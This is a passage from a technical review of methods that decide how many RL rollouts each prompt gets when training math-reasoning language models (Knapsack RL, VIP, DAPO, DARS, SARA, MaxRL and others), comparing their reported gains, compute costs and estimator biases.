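A Beta distribution also lets us average a prompt's value over the uncertainty in p. A prompt with no results has an estimated success rate of 50%, but its true rate could easily be close to 0% or 100%. Its expected p(1−p) is 0.167, compared with 0.248 for a prompt with 50 successes in 100 attempts. The score is therefore higher for the prompt whose difficulty is better known. This is sensible for getting a mixed group now, but the score doesn't include the value of what a few rollouts would reveal about an unfamiliar prompt.

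VIP also uses results on similar prompts to estimate a prompt's success rate. A small language model turns each prompt into a list of 384 numbers, so that prompts with similar text have similar lists. A Gaussian process, a statistical method for predicting values from nearby examples, then makes the estimate. If the model being trained starts solving several geometry problems, the estimates for similar problems rise even before it tries them again.

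Nguyen and colleagues tested these predictions over 55 training steps with two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math. The predictions had a consistently lower average error than those from a moving average or ridge regression, a simpler prediction method. They may still be wrong when two problems share most of their wording but differ greatly in difficulty.

None of this helps before training, when the model has no results. *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) therefore takes its first estimates from a smaller model. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered every problem 16 times, and its success rate on each problem became the starting estimate for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Because the two models differ, the method gives those 16 answers only as much weight as four from the model being trained. It chooses which prompts to use and samples eight rollouts for each.

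Across 16 runs of each method, adding the starting estimates reduced silent groups in the first ten steps by 55%. Final accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 0.7 percentage points higher, but the confidence interval ran from −2.2 to +3.5. Wasting fewer rollouts early in training therefore didn't measurably improve accuracy. The training set had only 250 problems, and each run lasted 60 steps.

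Sha and colleagues also combined the starting estimates with DAPO, a training method that replaces silent groups with new ones until the batch is full. This cut the number of generated rollouts from 8,256 to 7,381 at the same MATH500 accuracy, averaged over three runs. The starting estimates, however, require 4,000 answers from the smaller, three-billion-parameter model. If each of those answers takes three-sevenths of the compute of a rollout, saving 875 rollouts per run would offset them after about two training runs on the same problems.

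### How much training improves

Li and colleagues compared Knapsack RL with ordinary GRPO on four models, using 2,048 rollouts per step for 1,000 steps. The share of rollouts with a nonzero gradient was about 20–40% higher with Knapsack RL, and it did not clearly decline late in training as it did with GRPO. Knapsack RL gave some prompts as many as 93 rollouts.

They report average improvements of 2–4 points over six benchmarks. The printed averages match the individual scores only if AIME, which combines the 2024 and 2025 competitions, counts twice. Recalculating every average in this way gives the following results:

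| Model | GRPO | Knapsack RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.9 | 49.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 43.2 | 45.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 61.3 | 61.9 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.2 | 47.5 | 2.3 |

For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the original 2025 paper reports a GRPO average of 59.2, which would make the gain 2.7 points. The individual scores average 61.3, so either the reported average or one of the scores is wrong. If the individual scores are right, the remaining gain comes entirely from the science benchmark GPQA, and average performance on mathematics falls slightly. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version, by Li and colleagues, still gives a range of 2–4 points. The scores in the 2025 paper roughly support that range for three of the four models.

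The estimate that equal division needs twice as much compute comes from runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B at different budgets. At 1,024 rollouts per step, Knapsack RL averaged 45.5 and GRPO averaged 39.8. GRPO needed 2,048 rollouts per step to reach 45.2. This comparison counts rollouts, and answers to hard problems are often longer, so the saving in tokens or processor time could be smaller.

Knapsack RL also left fewer problems unsolved than GRPO. At the end of the Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs, the model failed every attempt at 3,596 of the 17,917 problems with Knapsack RL and 3,793 with GRPO. It succeeded on every attempt at 9,274 problems with Knapsack RL and 8,676 with GRPO. If these counts come from the training rollouts, both differences are probably exaggerated, because Knapsack RL gives easy problems fewer rollouts and hard problems more. A problem with a 95% success rate looks perfectly solved 90%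 of the time with two rollouts but only 66% of the time with eight, and a hard problem is less likely to look unsolved when it gets more attempts.

VIP's gains are sometimes larger but less consistent. Nguyen and colleagues trained three models with two algorithms and two budgets, then tested each on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Average accuracy rose in 19 of the 24 comparisons, fell in three and stayed the same in two, with a mean gain of about two points. At the smaller budget, the biggest improvement on AIME 2024 was for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained with RLOO, from 3.4% to 9.7%, but the baseline was unusually weak. It scored 3.0% with twice the budget, which suggests that differences of a few points can easily come from chance.

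Two alternatives to VIP's rule scored lower on AIME 2024 with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Weighting prompts by 1−p gave 6.8% and favouring prompts with the least varied results gave 4.9%, compared with 9.7% for VIP. Weighting by 1−p favours rare successes much less strongly than the inverse-p rule does. Without a minimum, it would divide the 32 rollouts in the example into about 13, 11, 7 and 1. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when most of the budget goes to the prompts with the rarest successes.

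Zong and colleagues give the most useful check on Knapsack RL because they retrained it themselves, although as a competitor to their own method. Each run used 256,000 rollouts on half of the DAPO-Math-17K problems. These are the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | Knapsack RL | CERO | CERO with shuffled prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 30.2 | 29.5 | 32.8 | 29.2 |
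| Qwen3-4B-Base | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.4 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.2 | 41.8 | 41.8 | 40.2 |

Knapsack RL beat GRPO by about 1.5 points on two models and lost by 0.7 on the third, where Li and colleagues had found their largest gain. These runs were shorter than theirs, which may partly explain the results. At eight rollouts per prompt, 256,000 rollouts cover the data only about three and a half times, and Knapsack RL gives every prompt the same number of rollouts in the first pass. Li and colleagues' runs covered their data about 14 times, so the method had much longer to use its estimates.

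Zong and colleagues also measured the share of groups that were mixed. It was 57.3% for CERO, 52.7% when they kept CERO's schedule but assigned its groups to random prompts, and 48.7% for Knapsack RL. This measure counts a group of two the same as a group of 90, so it disadvantages Knapsack RL, while counting rollouts favors it. CERO's share was higher partly because it chose prompts with predicted success rates between 40% and 60% about 1.7 times as often as random selection would, and the hardest and easiest prompts about 0.65 times as often.

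That preference may matter when the aim is to solve more problems at least once. On Qwen3-4B-Base, CERO had the highest average score, but Knapsack RL solved more problems within 16 attempts (67.1% against 65.5%). The order reversed on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the evidence for a trade-off is weak.

The case for varying the number of rollouts per step is also weak. Across three random seeds on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, CERO averaged 32.3, compared with 31.1 for a version that used the same number in every step. The standard deviations were 0.9 and 0.7, so three seeds are too few to establish a difference of this size. CERO also stayed close to an even schedule. At the point of largest deviation, it was 1,920 rollouts ahead, less than 1% of the budget, so it is hard to see how timing alone could produce a gain of more than a point.

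## Sampling until successes and failures both appear

Knapsack RL and VIP set the number of rollouts for each prompt before sampling any of them, so an outdated estimate can send a whole group of rollouts to the wrong prompt. A trainer can instead draw a few rollouts, check their rewards, and then keep sampling, stop, or drop the prompt. Methods that do this differ mainly in how they handle prompts whose first few rollouts all fail.

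### Refilling the batch

The simplest version is dynamic sampling, part of the training method DAPO (2025). The trainer draws more prompts than it needs, samples a full group of answers for each, and discards groups whose answers all succeed or all fail. If too few groups remain to fill the batch, it draws more prompts.

If a share m of groups is mixed, the trainer must sample about B/m groups to fill a batch of B mixed ones. For groups of eight on Big-Math, m is 56% according to Bay and Yearick's figures. A batch of 512 would then need about 914 groups, or 7,300 rollouts, and the trainer would discard about 3,200 of those rollouts. At the worst point of Li and colleagues' diagnostic run, when only about 5% of groups were mixed, each usable group would have taken 160 rollouts.

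The number of rollouts needed can be higher in practice. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse*, ran DAPO with its official setting, which draws 1,536 prompts to fill a batch of 512. With eight rollouts per prompt, each step generates 12,288 rollouts, and two-thirds of them are not used in the update.

Discarding a silent group, in which every answer succeeds or every answer fails, loses no gradient but wastes the compute used to sample it. Most of this waste falls on the hardest and easiest prompts. With eight rollouts per visit, a prompt with a 1% success rate survives the filter on 7.7% of its visits, while one with a 50% success rate survives on 99%. When a discarded hard prompt comes up again, eight new rollouts are sampled and the earlier ones are not reused. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforce-Ada*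 that this filtering concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty, and they propose to keep sampling the hard ones instead.

### Rules that persist

Their sequential method, Reinforce-Ada-Seq, works in rounds:

1. Sample a few answers to every active prompt.
2. Retire each prompt that has reached its quota of successes.
3. Repeat with the remaining prompts until none is left or each has reached the cap.

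A prompt with success rate p needs about K/p rollouts to reach a quota of K successes, because each success takes 1/p attempts on average. With K = 2, that is four rollouts at a 50% success rate and 40 at 5%. The actual numbers differ somewhat because sampling happens in rounds and is capped. Harder prompts get more rollouts even though the trainer never estimates p. Another version of Reinforce-Ada predicts p and divides the budget beforehand.

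A quota of successes does not guarantee that a group will also contain failures. At a 95% success rate, the first two answers are both right 90% of the time, and sampling can stop without a failure. Xiong and colleagues therefore also test a balanced version, which requires a quota of failures as well. Failures become rare once the model has mastered many prompts, and after about 300 steps the balanced version needed more and more rollouts to find them. At a 99% success rate, finding one failure takes 100 attempts on average. Knapsack RL would give the same prompt close to the minimum number of rollouts.

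DARS, the method in *Depth-Breadth Synergy in RLVR* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), keeps sampling for a slightly different reason, which is to correct the low weight that hard prompts have in the update. If advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, their absolute values in a group of n rollouts add up to 2nu(1−u), where u is the observed share of successes. In a group of eight, the total is 4 with four successes but only 1.75 with one.

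DARS samples a first group, measures the success rate u, and then adds rollouts until the total reaches a target. The equal-treatment schedule raises every prompt below 50% to the total of a prompt at 50%. The hardness-weighted schedule sets a higher target for harder prompts, which takes n/(2u) rollouts, including the first group of n. If the first group has eight rollouts and one success, equal treatment brings the prompt to 19 rollouts and hardness weighting brings it to 32, which is also the cap in the experiments. If the first group has no successes, the formula divides by zero, so the prompt gets the cap of 32.

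AERO, the method in *Train Less, Learn More*, continues sampling for prompts with no success, within a fixed budget. It first samples eight answers per prompt and reserves a shared pool of another eight per prompt. Each prompt with no success then gets two more answers at a time from the pool, until one succeeds or the pool is empty. For groups that still have no success, AERO adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure when it computes the baseline. After eight failures the baseline is 1/10 instead of 0, so each failure gets a small negative advantage. The resulting gradient only pushes the model away from the wrong answers it sampled.

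Zhang and colleagues' method, AR3PO, also samples in rounds and stops after the first one that contains a right answer, with a limit of eight rollouts, apparently in two rounds of four. If all eight fail, it replaces one of them with a right answer to the same prompt from an earlier step, if there is one. This can keep a rarely solved prompt useful for training, but only after the model has solved it once. In the version that scored best on average, the old answer affects only the group's mean and standard deviation, and the model trains on the seven remaining failures, each with an advantage of −0.38.

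Most of the rollouts AR3PO saves are on easy prompts, and this loses some signal. At a 90% success rate, four answers are all correct 66% of the time, compared with 43% for eight.

### Abandoning a prompt early

*Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach to hard prompts. Its method, SARA, starts with two rollouts. It keeps a prompt once the rollouts include both a success and a failure, and otherwise estimates the chance that a complete group would include both. If that chance falls below a threshold, SARA drops the prompt and uses the remaining rollouts on a new one.

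The estimate starts from the assumption that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Under that assumption, n failures in a row have probability 1/(n+1), and a full group of k failures has probability 1/(k+1). After n failures, the chance that the full group will be mixed is therefore

1 − (n+1)/(k+1) = (k−n)/(k+1)

For groups of eight, this is 67% after two failures, 56% after three and 44% after four. The default threshold is 45%, so SARA drops a prompt after four straight failures or four straight successes.

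Real success rates cluster near 0 and 1 much more than assumed, so 44% is probably too high an estimate of the chance of success for a prompt about to be dropped. Nomand and colleagues report an "abandonment loss" of 8.6% at this threshold, apparently the share of dropped prompts that would have produced a mixed group.

*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) describes *AdaRoll-GRPO*, which assigns a batch's rollouts one at a time, choosing the next prompt based on every prompt's count of attempts and successes so far. It calculates the best choice for each combination of counts before training, allowing for uncertainty about the success rates, and the trainer then looks up that choice. The total number of rollouts is the same as in ordinary GRPO. In an illustration with four prompts and 16 rollouts, two prompts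 that quickly produce both a success and a failure get two rollouts each, and the others get five and seven.

The best way to divide the rollout budget depends on the objective. One objective is to maximize the number of prompts with at least one success, and another is to maximize the lowest reward variance of any prompt in the batch.

### After eight failures

When a prompt has a 1% success rate, its first eight rollouts all fail on 92% of visits. The table covers this case and assumes a first group of eight for DARS, a quota of one success for Reinforce-Ada-Seq, and, for AERO, a batch in which 40% of prompts have failed eight times.

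| Method | What it does next | Further rollouts, at most | Chance of a success among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | Discards the group and draws a new prompt | 0 | none |
| AR3PO | Stops, and adds an old success if it has one | 0 | none |
| SARA | Has already dropped the prompt after four failures | 0 | none |
| AERO | Samples two at a time from the pool | about 20 | 18% |
| DARS | Samples up to the cap of 32 | 24 | 21% |
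| Reinforce-Ada-Seq, cap of 32 | Continues in rounds | 24 | 21% |
| Reinforce-Ada-Seq, cap of 128 | Continues in rounds | 120 | 70% |

AdaRoll-GRPO could either keep sampling a prompt after eight straight failures or move on, depending on its objective. Suppose the objective is to maximize the number of prompts solved at least once. If all success rates start out equally likely, the next rollout on this prompt has an estimated 10% chance of success, compared with 20% for a prompt with three failures, so the allocation policy should try the latter first. If the objective is instead to raise the lowest reward variance of any prompt in the batch, a single prompt whose rollouts all received the same reward keeps that minimum at zero, and the allocation policy has good reason to spend the remaining budget on it. A prompt the model can't solve at all could then use up much of the budget.

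Like larger groups, these stopping rules don't reduce the average number of rollouts needed to get a success on the prompt. SARA samples about four rollouts per visit and has a 3.9% chance of a success. Sampling until the first success, with a cap of 32, takes 27.5 rollouts on average and has a 27.5% chance. Both give about one percentage point of chance per rollout.

The disagreement is therefore about how much of the budget such prompts should get. Twenty-four more rollouts on the 1% prompt would produce 0.21 mixed groups on average, while 24 rollouts split across three new prompts from Big-Math would produce about 1.7. Continuing to sample the hard prompt would be justified only if a success on it were worth about eight ordinary mixed groups.

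In practice, though, the trainer doesn't know that p is 1%. If all success rates were equally likely at the start, a prompt whose first eight answers failed would have a 73% chance of at least one success in the next 24 attempts. Further sampling looks much more promising when most of the failing prompts are only moderately hard than when many are close to impossible.

Persistence also matters less if training returns to the prompt often. If the model doesn't improve, the prompt with a 1% success rate has a 43% chance of at least one success over 14 visits under SARA, 68% with groups of eight and 99% with up to 32 rollouts per visit. SARA uses fewer rollouts per prompt, so on the same budget it returns to the prompt sooner and more often. Waiting was the better choice if training on other prompts has raised the success rate by then. Otherwise, SARA will usually drop the prompt again.

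### The cost of caps and rounds

Any rule that samples until a success appears needs a cap, because sampling would otherwise never stop on a prompt with a success rate of zero. Even with a cap, unsolvable prompts can use many rollouts. Late in Li and colleagues' run, about 51 prompts per batch still failed every time. If none of them were solvable, a cap of 32 rollouts per prompt would use about 1,600 rollouts on them in every step, compared with 2,048 for the whole batch under ordinary GRPO. A cap of 128 would use about 6,500.

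Rounds also take time, because the next one can't start until the slowest answer in the current one has finished. Four rounds that each waited for an answer as slow as the 88-second one in the *EfficientRollout* measurements would take almost six minutes. Later rounds have fewer answers, which makes very slow ones rarer but leaves the hardware partly idle. These rounds also consist mostly of hard prompts, and Nomand and colleagues note that the answers in all-failure groups tend to be the longest.

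Savings in time are therefore smaller than savings in rollouts:

| Comparison | Fewer rollouts | Less time |
|---|---|---|
| AR3PO against GRPO with 8, Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 20% (generation only) |
| DARS, equal treatment, against 32 for every prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 60% | 34% (whole step) |
| DARS, hardness-weighted, against 32 for every prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37% | 14% (whole step) |

Reinforce-Ada shows the same effect in the other direction. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the balanced version sampled about eight to ten answers per prompt, or 2 to 2.5 times as many as GRPO with groups of four. It took 290 seconds per step, compared with 102 for GRPO. Without the model update, which took about 15 seconds and used four answers per prompt in both cases, the step took about 3.2 times as long as GRPO's.

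Sampling one answer at a time is the extreme case. If followed literally, AdaRoll-GRPO's policy needs each reward before it can choose the next prompt, so 16 rollouts would take 16 rounds. Running many small batches in parallel could reduce the delay.

With asynchronous generation, the trainer can start a new answer whenever one finishes. Extra attempts at hard prompts can then use processors that would otherwise sit idle while the last long answers finish, so some of them add almost no time. Xiong and colleagues expect an asynchronous version of their method to be much faster, but their reported times come from synchronous rounds. Yang and colleagues already use asynchronous scheduling within the generation stage, which reduces the delay from unequal groups.

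When a success arrives, other answers to the same prompt may be half finished, and the trainer must either finish or cancel them. Cancelling favours short answers, because they finish first. If generation continues while the model updates, the rollouts in one group can come from different versions of the model, with different success rates.

### What the gains were measured against

The papers report gains over quite different baselines. The table gives changes in average accuracy, in percentage points, on each paper's own mathematics benchmarks.

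| Method | Model | Baseline | Rollouts compared with baseline | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AERO | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GRPO, 16 | equal | +0.5 |
| AERO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO, 16 | equal | +1.1 |
| Reinforce-Ada, balanced | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GRPO, 8 | equal to 25% more | +1.5 |
| Reinforce-Ada, balanced | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GRPO, 4 | 2 to 2.5 times | +2.3 |
| DARS, hardness-weighted | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Dr. GRPO, 8 | 3 times | +0.4 |
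| DARS, hardness-weighted | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Dr. GRPO, 8 | 2.5 times | +2.0 |
| DARS, hardness-weighted | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Dr. GRPO, 32 | 25% fewer | −0.1 |
| DARS, hardness-weighted | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Dr. GRPO, 32 | 37% fewer | +0.3 |
| AR3PO | Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO, 8 | 29% fewer | +0.9 |
| AR3PO | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GRPO, 8 | 16% fewer | +1.3 |
| SARA | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO, 8 | 3.3 times | +6.8 |
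| SARA | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DAPO's dynamic sampling | 22% fewer | −0.7 |

AERO is the clearest case of equal rollouts, and its gains in mathematics are weak, with p-values against GRPO of 0.28 for the smaller model and 0.05 for the larger one. On programming problems, accuracy rose more convincingly, from 23.8% to 26.4%. The bigger benefit is faster training. AERO discards many answers before the update and trains on about 4.6 of the 16 per prompt, which cut the smaller model's step from 34 minutes to 19. Because AERO changes both the sampling and the update, the comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of the extra attempts at failed prompts.

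Most comparisons in *Reinforce-Ada* are with GRPO using groups of four, which samples far fewer answers, although the abstract describes the gains as coming at the same total inference budget. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, the balanced version raised the average from 53.3 to 54.6 but made each step take 59% longer. The comparison with groups of eight is much fairer, and Reinforce-Ada still gains 1.5 points there while training on only four answers per prompt. It also slightly outscored GRPO with groups of 16, by 47.6 to 47.3. Xiong and colleagues had removed every prompt that the starting model failed 16 times out of 16, so the main results provide little evidence about the hardest prompts.

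DARS improved pass@128 more than it improved average accuracy. Compared with groups of 32, the hardness-weighted schedule raised pass@128 by 2.2 points on the smaller model and 3.2 on the larger one, with fewer rollouts. Part of this gain probably comes from how Yang and colleagues chose the checkpoints. For the baselines, they took the checkpoint with the best average accuracy. For DARS, they took the one with the best pass@128 among those that beat the baseline's average accuracy. This favours DARS because pass@128 peaks and then declines during training. Even so, DARS reaches the highest peak pass@128 in their training curves.

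They also tested a version that measures difficulty once, with the starting model, and keeps the same allocation throughout. Its average accuracy was almost identical, but its pass@128 was 1.7 and 2.4 points lower than with fresh measurements. This is some evidence that using current rewards helps with the harder problems.

Using more prompts per step raised average accuracy at least as much as DARS did. Increasing the batch from 128 prompts to 3,072, with eight rollouts each, added 1.9 points on the smaller model and 2.4 on the larger one. Going from eight rollouts per prompt to 32 also raised average accuracy on both models, and lowered pass@128 on only one of them. These results are more mixed than the ICML 2026 abstract of *Depth-Breadth Synergy in RLVR* suggests when it describes simply enlarging rollout groups as ineffective and sometimes harmful.

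AR3PO is the only method in the table that beat ordinary GRPO with fewer rollouts, and it roughly matched DAPO with about a quarter as many. After the first pass through the data, the share of prompts with no right answer fell from about 30% to below 20%, while GRPO's stayed near 30%. Most of that gap comes from reusing old answers, which filled in for about 10% of prompts, so it doesn't show that the model had become better at solving them. Zhang and colleagues report that AR3PO needed a ninth as many rollouts as DAPO on a 32-billion-parameter model, but they took DAPO's accuracy from its published curve instead of rerunning it.

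SARA's large gain over GRPO comes from a comparison in which both made the same number of updates but SARA sampled more than three times as many answers. DPS, a method that selects prompts by predicted difficulty, reached almost the same accuracy as SARA (53.1 against 53.3) with GRPO's rollout budget. Combining SARA and DPS gave 54.9 with 1.4 times GRPO's rollouts, which supports early abandonment better than SARA's results alone. However, DAPO's dynamic sampling beat GRPO by 7.5 points in these runs, compared with at most 1.3 points in the mathematics comparisons from the AR3PO, Reinforce-Ada and AERO papers. Only about 26% of GRPO's groups here contained both successes and failures, which may explain part of the difference. The experiments used two small models on a single GPU, so the result needs replication.

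Moradi Kalarde and colleagues report that AdaRoll-GRPO consistently improves on GRPO across several models and datasets with the same total number of rollouts.

Xiong and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether continuing to sample hard prompts helps. They built a training set of prompts that the starting model had solved only once or twice in 16 attempts, and later tested 5,000 of them, grouped by difficulty. On 984 of these, the starting model failed all 16 new attempts. After training, average accuracy on those 984 was 34.1% with GRPO, 34.9% with DAPO and 36.7% with Reinforce-Ada, which continues sampling. The extra sampling helped, but most of the improvement came without it. DAPO did slightly better than GRPO even though these are the prompts its filter discards most often.

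## Training on unequal groups and isolated successes

What a model learns from a correct answer to a hard prompt depends partly on how much weight the answer gets in training. It may be the only success in a group with several hundred failures, and groups in the same batch may differ greatly in size. Formulas that work well for groups of eight rollouts can then give the answer too much or too little weight. An answer graded as correct may also be wrong.

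### One success among many failures

When one rollout in a group of n succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of √(n−1) and gives each failure −1/√(n−1). The table compares these advantages with those from two alternatives. One omits the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. The other divides by the group's mean reward instead. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that, for a success rate p, this gives each success an advantage of (1−p)/p and each failure −1.

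| Divide by | Group size | Advantage of the success | Advantage of each failure | Size of the prompt's update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| Standard deviation | 512 | +22.6 | −0.044 | 0.044 |
| Nothing | 8 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 0.11 |
| Nothing | 512 | +0.998 | −0.002 | 0.002 |
| Mean reward | 8 | +7 | −1 | 0.88 |
| Mean reward | 512 | +511 | −1 | 0.998 |

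The last column assumes that the trainer averages over the rollouts in each group. Under GRPO, the success's advantage grows more than eightfold from n = 8 to n = 512, but the prompt's update shrinks because the success is only one of the 512 answers being averaged. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the update almost disappears at n = 512. Dividing by the mean reward instead keeps the update near 1 at both sizes.

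If the trainer instead averages over every rollout in the batch, each prompt counts in proportion to its number of rollouts. A prompt with 90 rollouts then counts 45 times as much as a prompt with two, apart from any difference in their advantages. Dividing each group's contribution by its size removes this effect. *SERA* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) includes a correction for the same problem in its method for allocating rollouts.

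Changing the divisor doesn't make a single success more informative. The update raises the probability of every token in that answer, including false starts and irrelevant steps. A second success would halve the weight of anything peculiar to the first, but finding one takes another 1/p rollouts on average. Some objectives rely even more heavily on one answer. *Don't Let Gains FADE* describes a version of pass@k training in which a success gets an advantage of 1 if it is the only one in its group and 0 if there are two or more.

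### Stopping at a success inflates the estimate

Suppose a trainer samples until the first success, which arrives on rollout N, and records 1/N as the prompt's success rate. The average of that estimate is

p × ln(1/p) / (1−p)

For p = 0.01, the average estimate is about 0.047, nearly five times the true rate. The typical search is long and gives an estimate near or below 1%, but a few searches succeed within three rollouts and give estimates of 100%, 50% or 33%. Fewer than a tenth of searches end within ten rollouts, but they contribute about 60% of the average.

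The standard correction requires at least two successes. If the trainer stops at the Kth success, the last rollout is a success by design, so it says nothing about the success rate. Leaving it out gives

estimated success rate = (K−1) / (N−1)

which is correct on average for any K of 2 or more. If the second success comes on rollout 120, the plain estimate is 2/120, or 1.7%, and the corrected one is 1/119, or 0.8%. With K = 2 and p = 0.01, the plain estimate averages about 1.9%. If sampling reaches a cap before the Kth success, the ordinary share of successes is the right estimate for that prompt, and the two rules together stay correct on average. Trainers that sample in rounds can apply the same formula by numbering the rollouts in advance and counting only up to the Kth success.

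Xiong and colleagues estimate a prompt's success rate as the share of successes among all its sampled answers, without this correction. Sampling in rounds and capping the total reduce the bias but don't remove it. With rounds of four, a quota of one success and a cap of 32, a prompt with a true success rate of 1% gets an average estimate of 2.5%. DARS uses a first group of fixed size to choose its extra rollouts, so the success rate from that group alone has no stopping bias. Knapsack RL and VIP avoid the bias by fixing every group size before sampling.

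The corrected estimate is better for labeling a prompt's difficulty or planning its next budget. But if the trainer weights the prompt by 1/p, the plain ratio N/K is the better choice, because it averages exactly 1/p when there is no cap. With K = 2, the inverse of the corrected estimate would average about twice that. One version of Xiong and colleagues' method weights prompts by an estimate of 1/p, so their plain ratio is better there.

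Selecting which rollouts to finish can also distort the gradient. *PAIR* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026) starts from Zhou and colleagues' description of the gradient as an average over pairs of rollouts. If a trainer finishes only the rollouts that look promising after a few hundred tokens, the resulting pairs are unrepresentative. Dividing each pair's contribution by the probability that the trainer would finish both rollouts restores the right average. For example, if the trainer finishes one rollout with probability 1/2 and the other, independently, with probability 1/4, the pair gets a weight of 8.

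This correction requires every rollout to have some chance of completion, and the trainer must set that chance before seeing the rewards, so it doesn't cover a rule that stops because a success has appeared. It is also inexact if the trainer divides by the group's standard deviation or limits large changes in probability, as GRPO normally does.

### From average success to its logarithm

Extra rollouts on hard prompts can also change the training objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average success rate, so a gain of one percentage point counts the same on every prompt. But if the trainer adds up the contributions of all rollouts, a prompt with twice as many rollouts counts about twice as much. Giving each prompt rollouts in proportion to 1/p, where p is its success rate, therefore multiplies its gradient by 1/p, which gives the gradient of log p.

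Yang and colleagues show that the two DARS schedules change the objective in this way. The hardness-weighted schedule maximises the average of log p, while equal treatment maximises the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a milder effect. In large groups, as Bay and Yearick explain, it makes training maximise 2 arcsin √p. The table shows how much each objective values three gains of one percentage point:

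| Objective | From 1% to 2% | From 50% to 51% | From 98% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GRPO with division | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Log-odds | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| Logarithm | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Only the logarithm gives extra weight to just the hard prompts. GRPO and the log-odds also give extra weight to the rare failures on prompts the model almost always answers correctly.

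*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reaches the logarithm by changing the weights and keeping the group size the same for every prompt. Its method, MaxRL, averages the gradients of the successful rollouts, dividing by the number of successes K instead of the number of rollouts n. Successful rollouts are a random sample of the model's right answers, and the average gradient over right answers is the gradient of log p. A group with no success contributes nothing, so the expected update is

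(1 − (1−p)ⁿ) × gradient of log p

The first factor is pass@n. The same update also equals the sum of the gradients of pass@k for k from 1 to n, each weighted by 1/k. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term.

In MaxRL, more rollouts bring the objective closer to the logarithm of the success rate, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning they only make the gradient less noisy. A prompt with a 1% success rate gets a weight of 100 under the logarithm and 1 under average success. The practical version of MaxRL, which also subtracts a baseline, gives it a weight of about 7 with eight rollouts, 72 with 128 and 99 with 512. GRPO's weight levels off at about 10 as the number of rollouts grows.

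*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses the same weighting but gives wrong answers no weight. It also confirms that reweighting is limited, because training with a small group still neglects prompts that the model rarely solves. Xiong and colleagues make the same objection to weighting by 1/p alone.

The evidence for MaxRL is strongest on coverage. In mazes, models trained using MaxRL with four rollouts per prompt did better than models trained using RLOO, an algorithm that maximises average success, with 128. MaxRL with 16 rollouts also beat GRPO with 128. Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base were then trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with 16 rollouts per prompt. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's pass@1 on four benchmarks. In seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, it also had higher pass@k than both GRPO and the base model.

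On grade-school mathematics with a 360-million-parameter model, MaxRL improved more slowly at first and overtook the other methods after about 30 passes through the data, so a short trial would have favoured GRPO. *SERA* reports better coverage than MaxRL at the same budget. It gives low-success prompts more rollouts to offset MaxRL's weaker effect on them. The choice of divisor may matter less in other settings. *ANCORA* (2026), a system that generates its own training problems, found no large or consistent difference between dividing by the mean and by the standard deviation, though its early runs were not a controlled comparison.

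Under the logarithm, an improvement from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as one from 50% to 100%. That makes sense if users will sample many answers and check them, as with formal proofs or programs that have good tests. It also makes sense early in a long run, when a small gain on a hard prompt makes mixed groups more likely later. If the model will answer each question once, average success is closer to what users want. A trainer who uses the logarithm anyway may give up reliable gains on ordinary questions for small gains on very hard ones.

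The choice of objective also explains why the allocation rules described earlier disagree. In an appendix, Xiong and colleagues derive how to divide rollouts to minimise noise when the trainer averages within each group, which keeps the number of rollouts from affecting a prompt's weight. If the objective is average success, rollouts should be proportional to √(p(1−p)), where p is the prompt's success rate. This is much like VIP's rule, and it gives a prompt with a 1% success rate a fifth as many rollouts as one with a 50% rate. If the objective is the logarithm of the success rate, rollouts should be proportional to √((1−p)/p), and the 1% prompt gets ten times as many as the 50% prompt.

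It is easy to apply the extra weight twice by sampling in proportion to 1/p and also multiplying the gradient by 1/p, which gives hard prompts a weight of 1/p². Xiong and colleagues avoid this in their estimation-based method by sampling in proportion to 1/√p and weighting the gradient by the remaining 1/√p. They compared this with sampling in proportion to 1/p with no extra weight. The average reward per prompt was similar, but with 1/p sampling the average reward per rollout eventually fell, because too much of the budget went to hard prompts.

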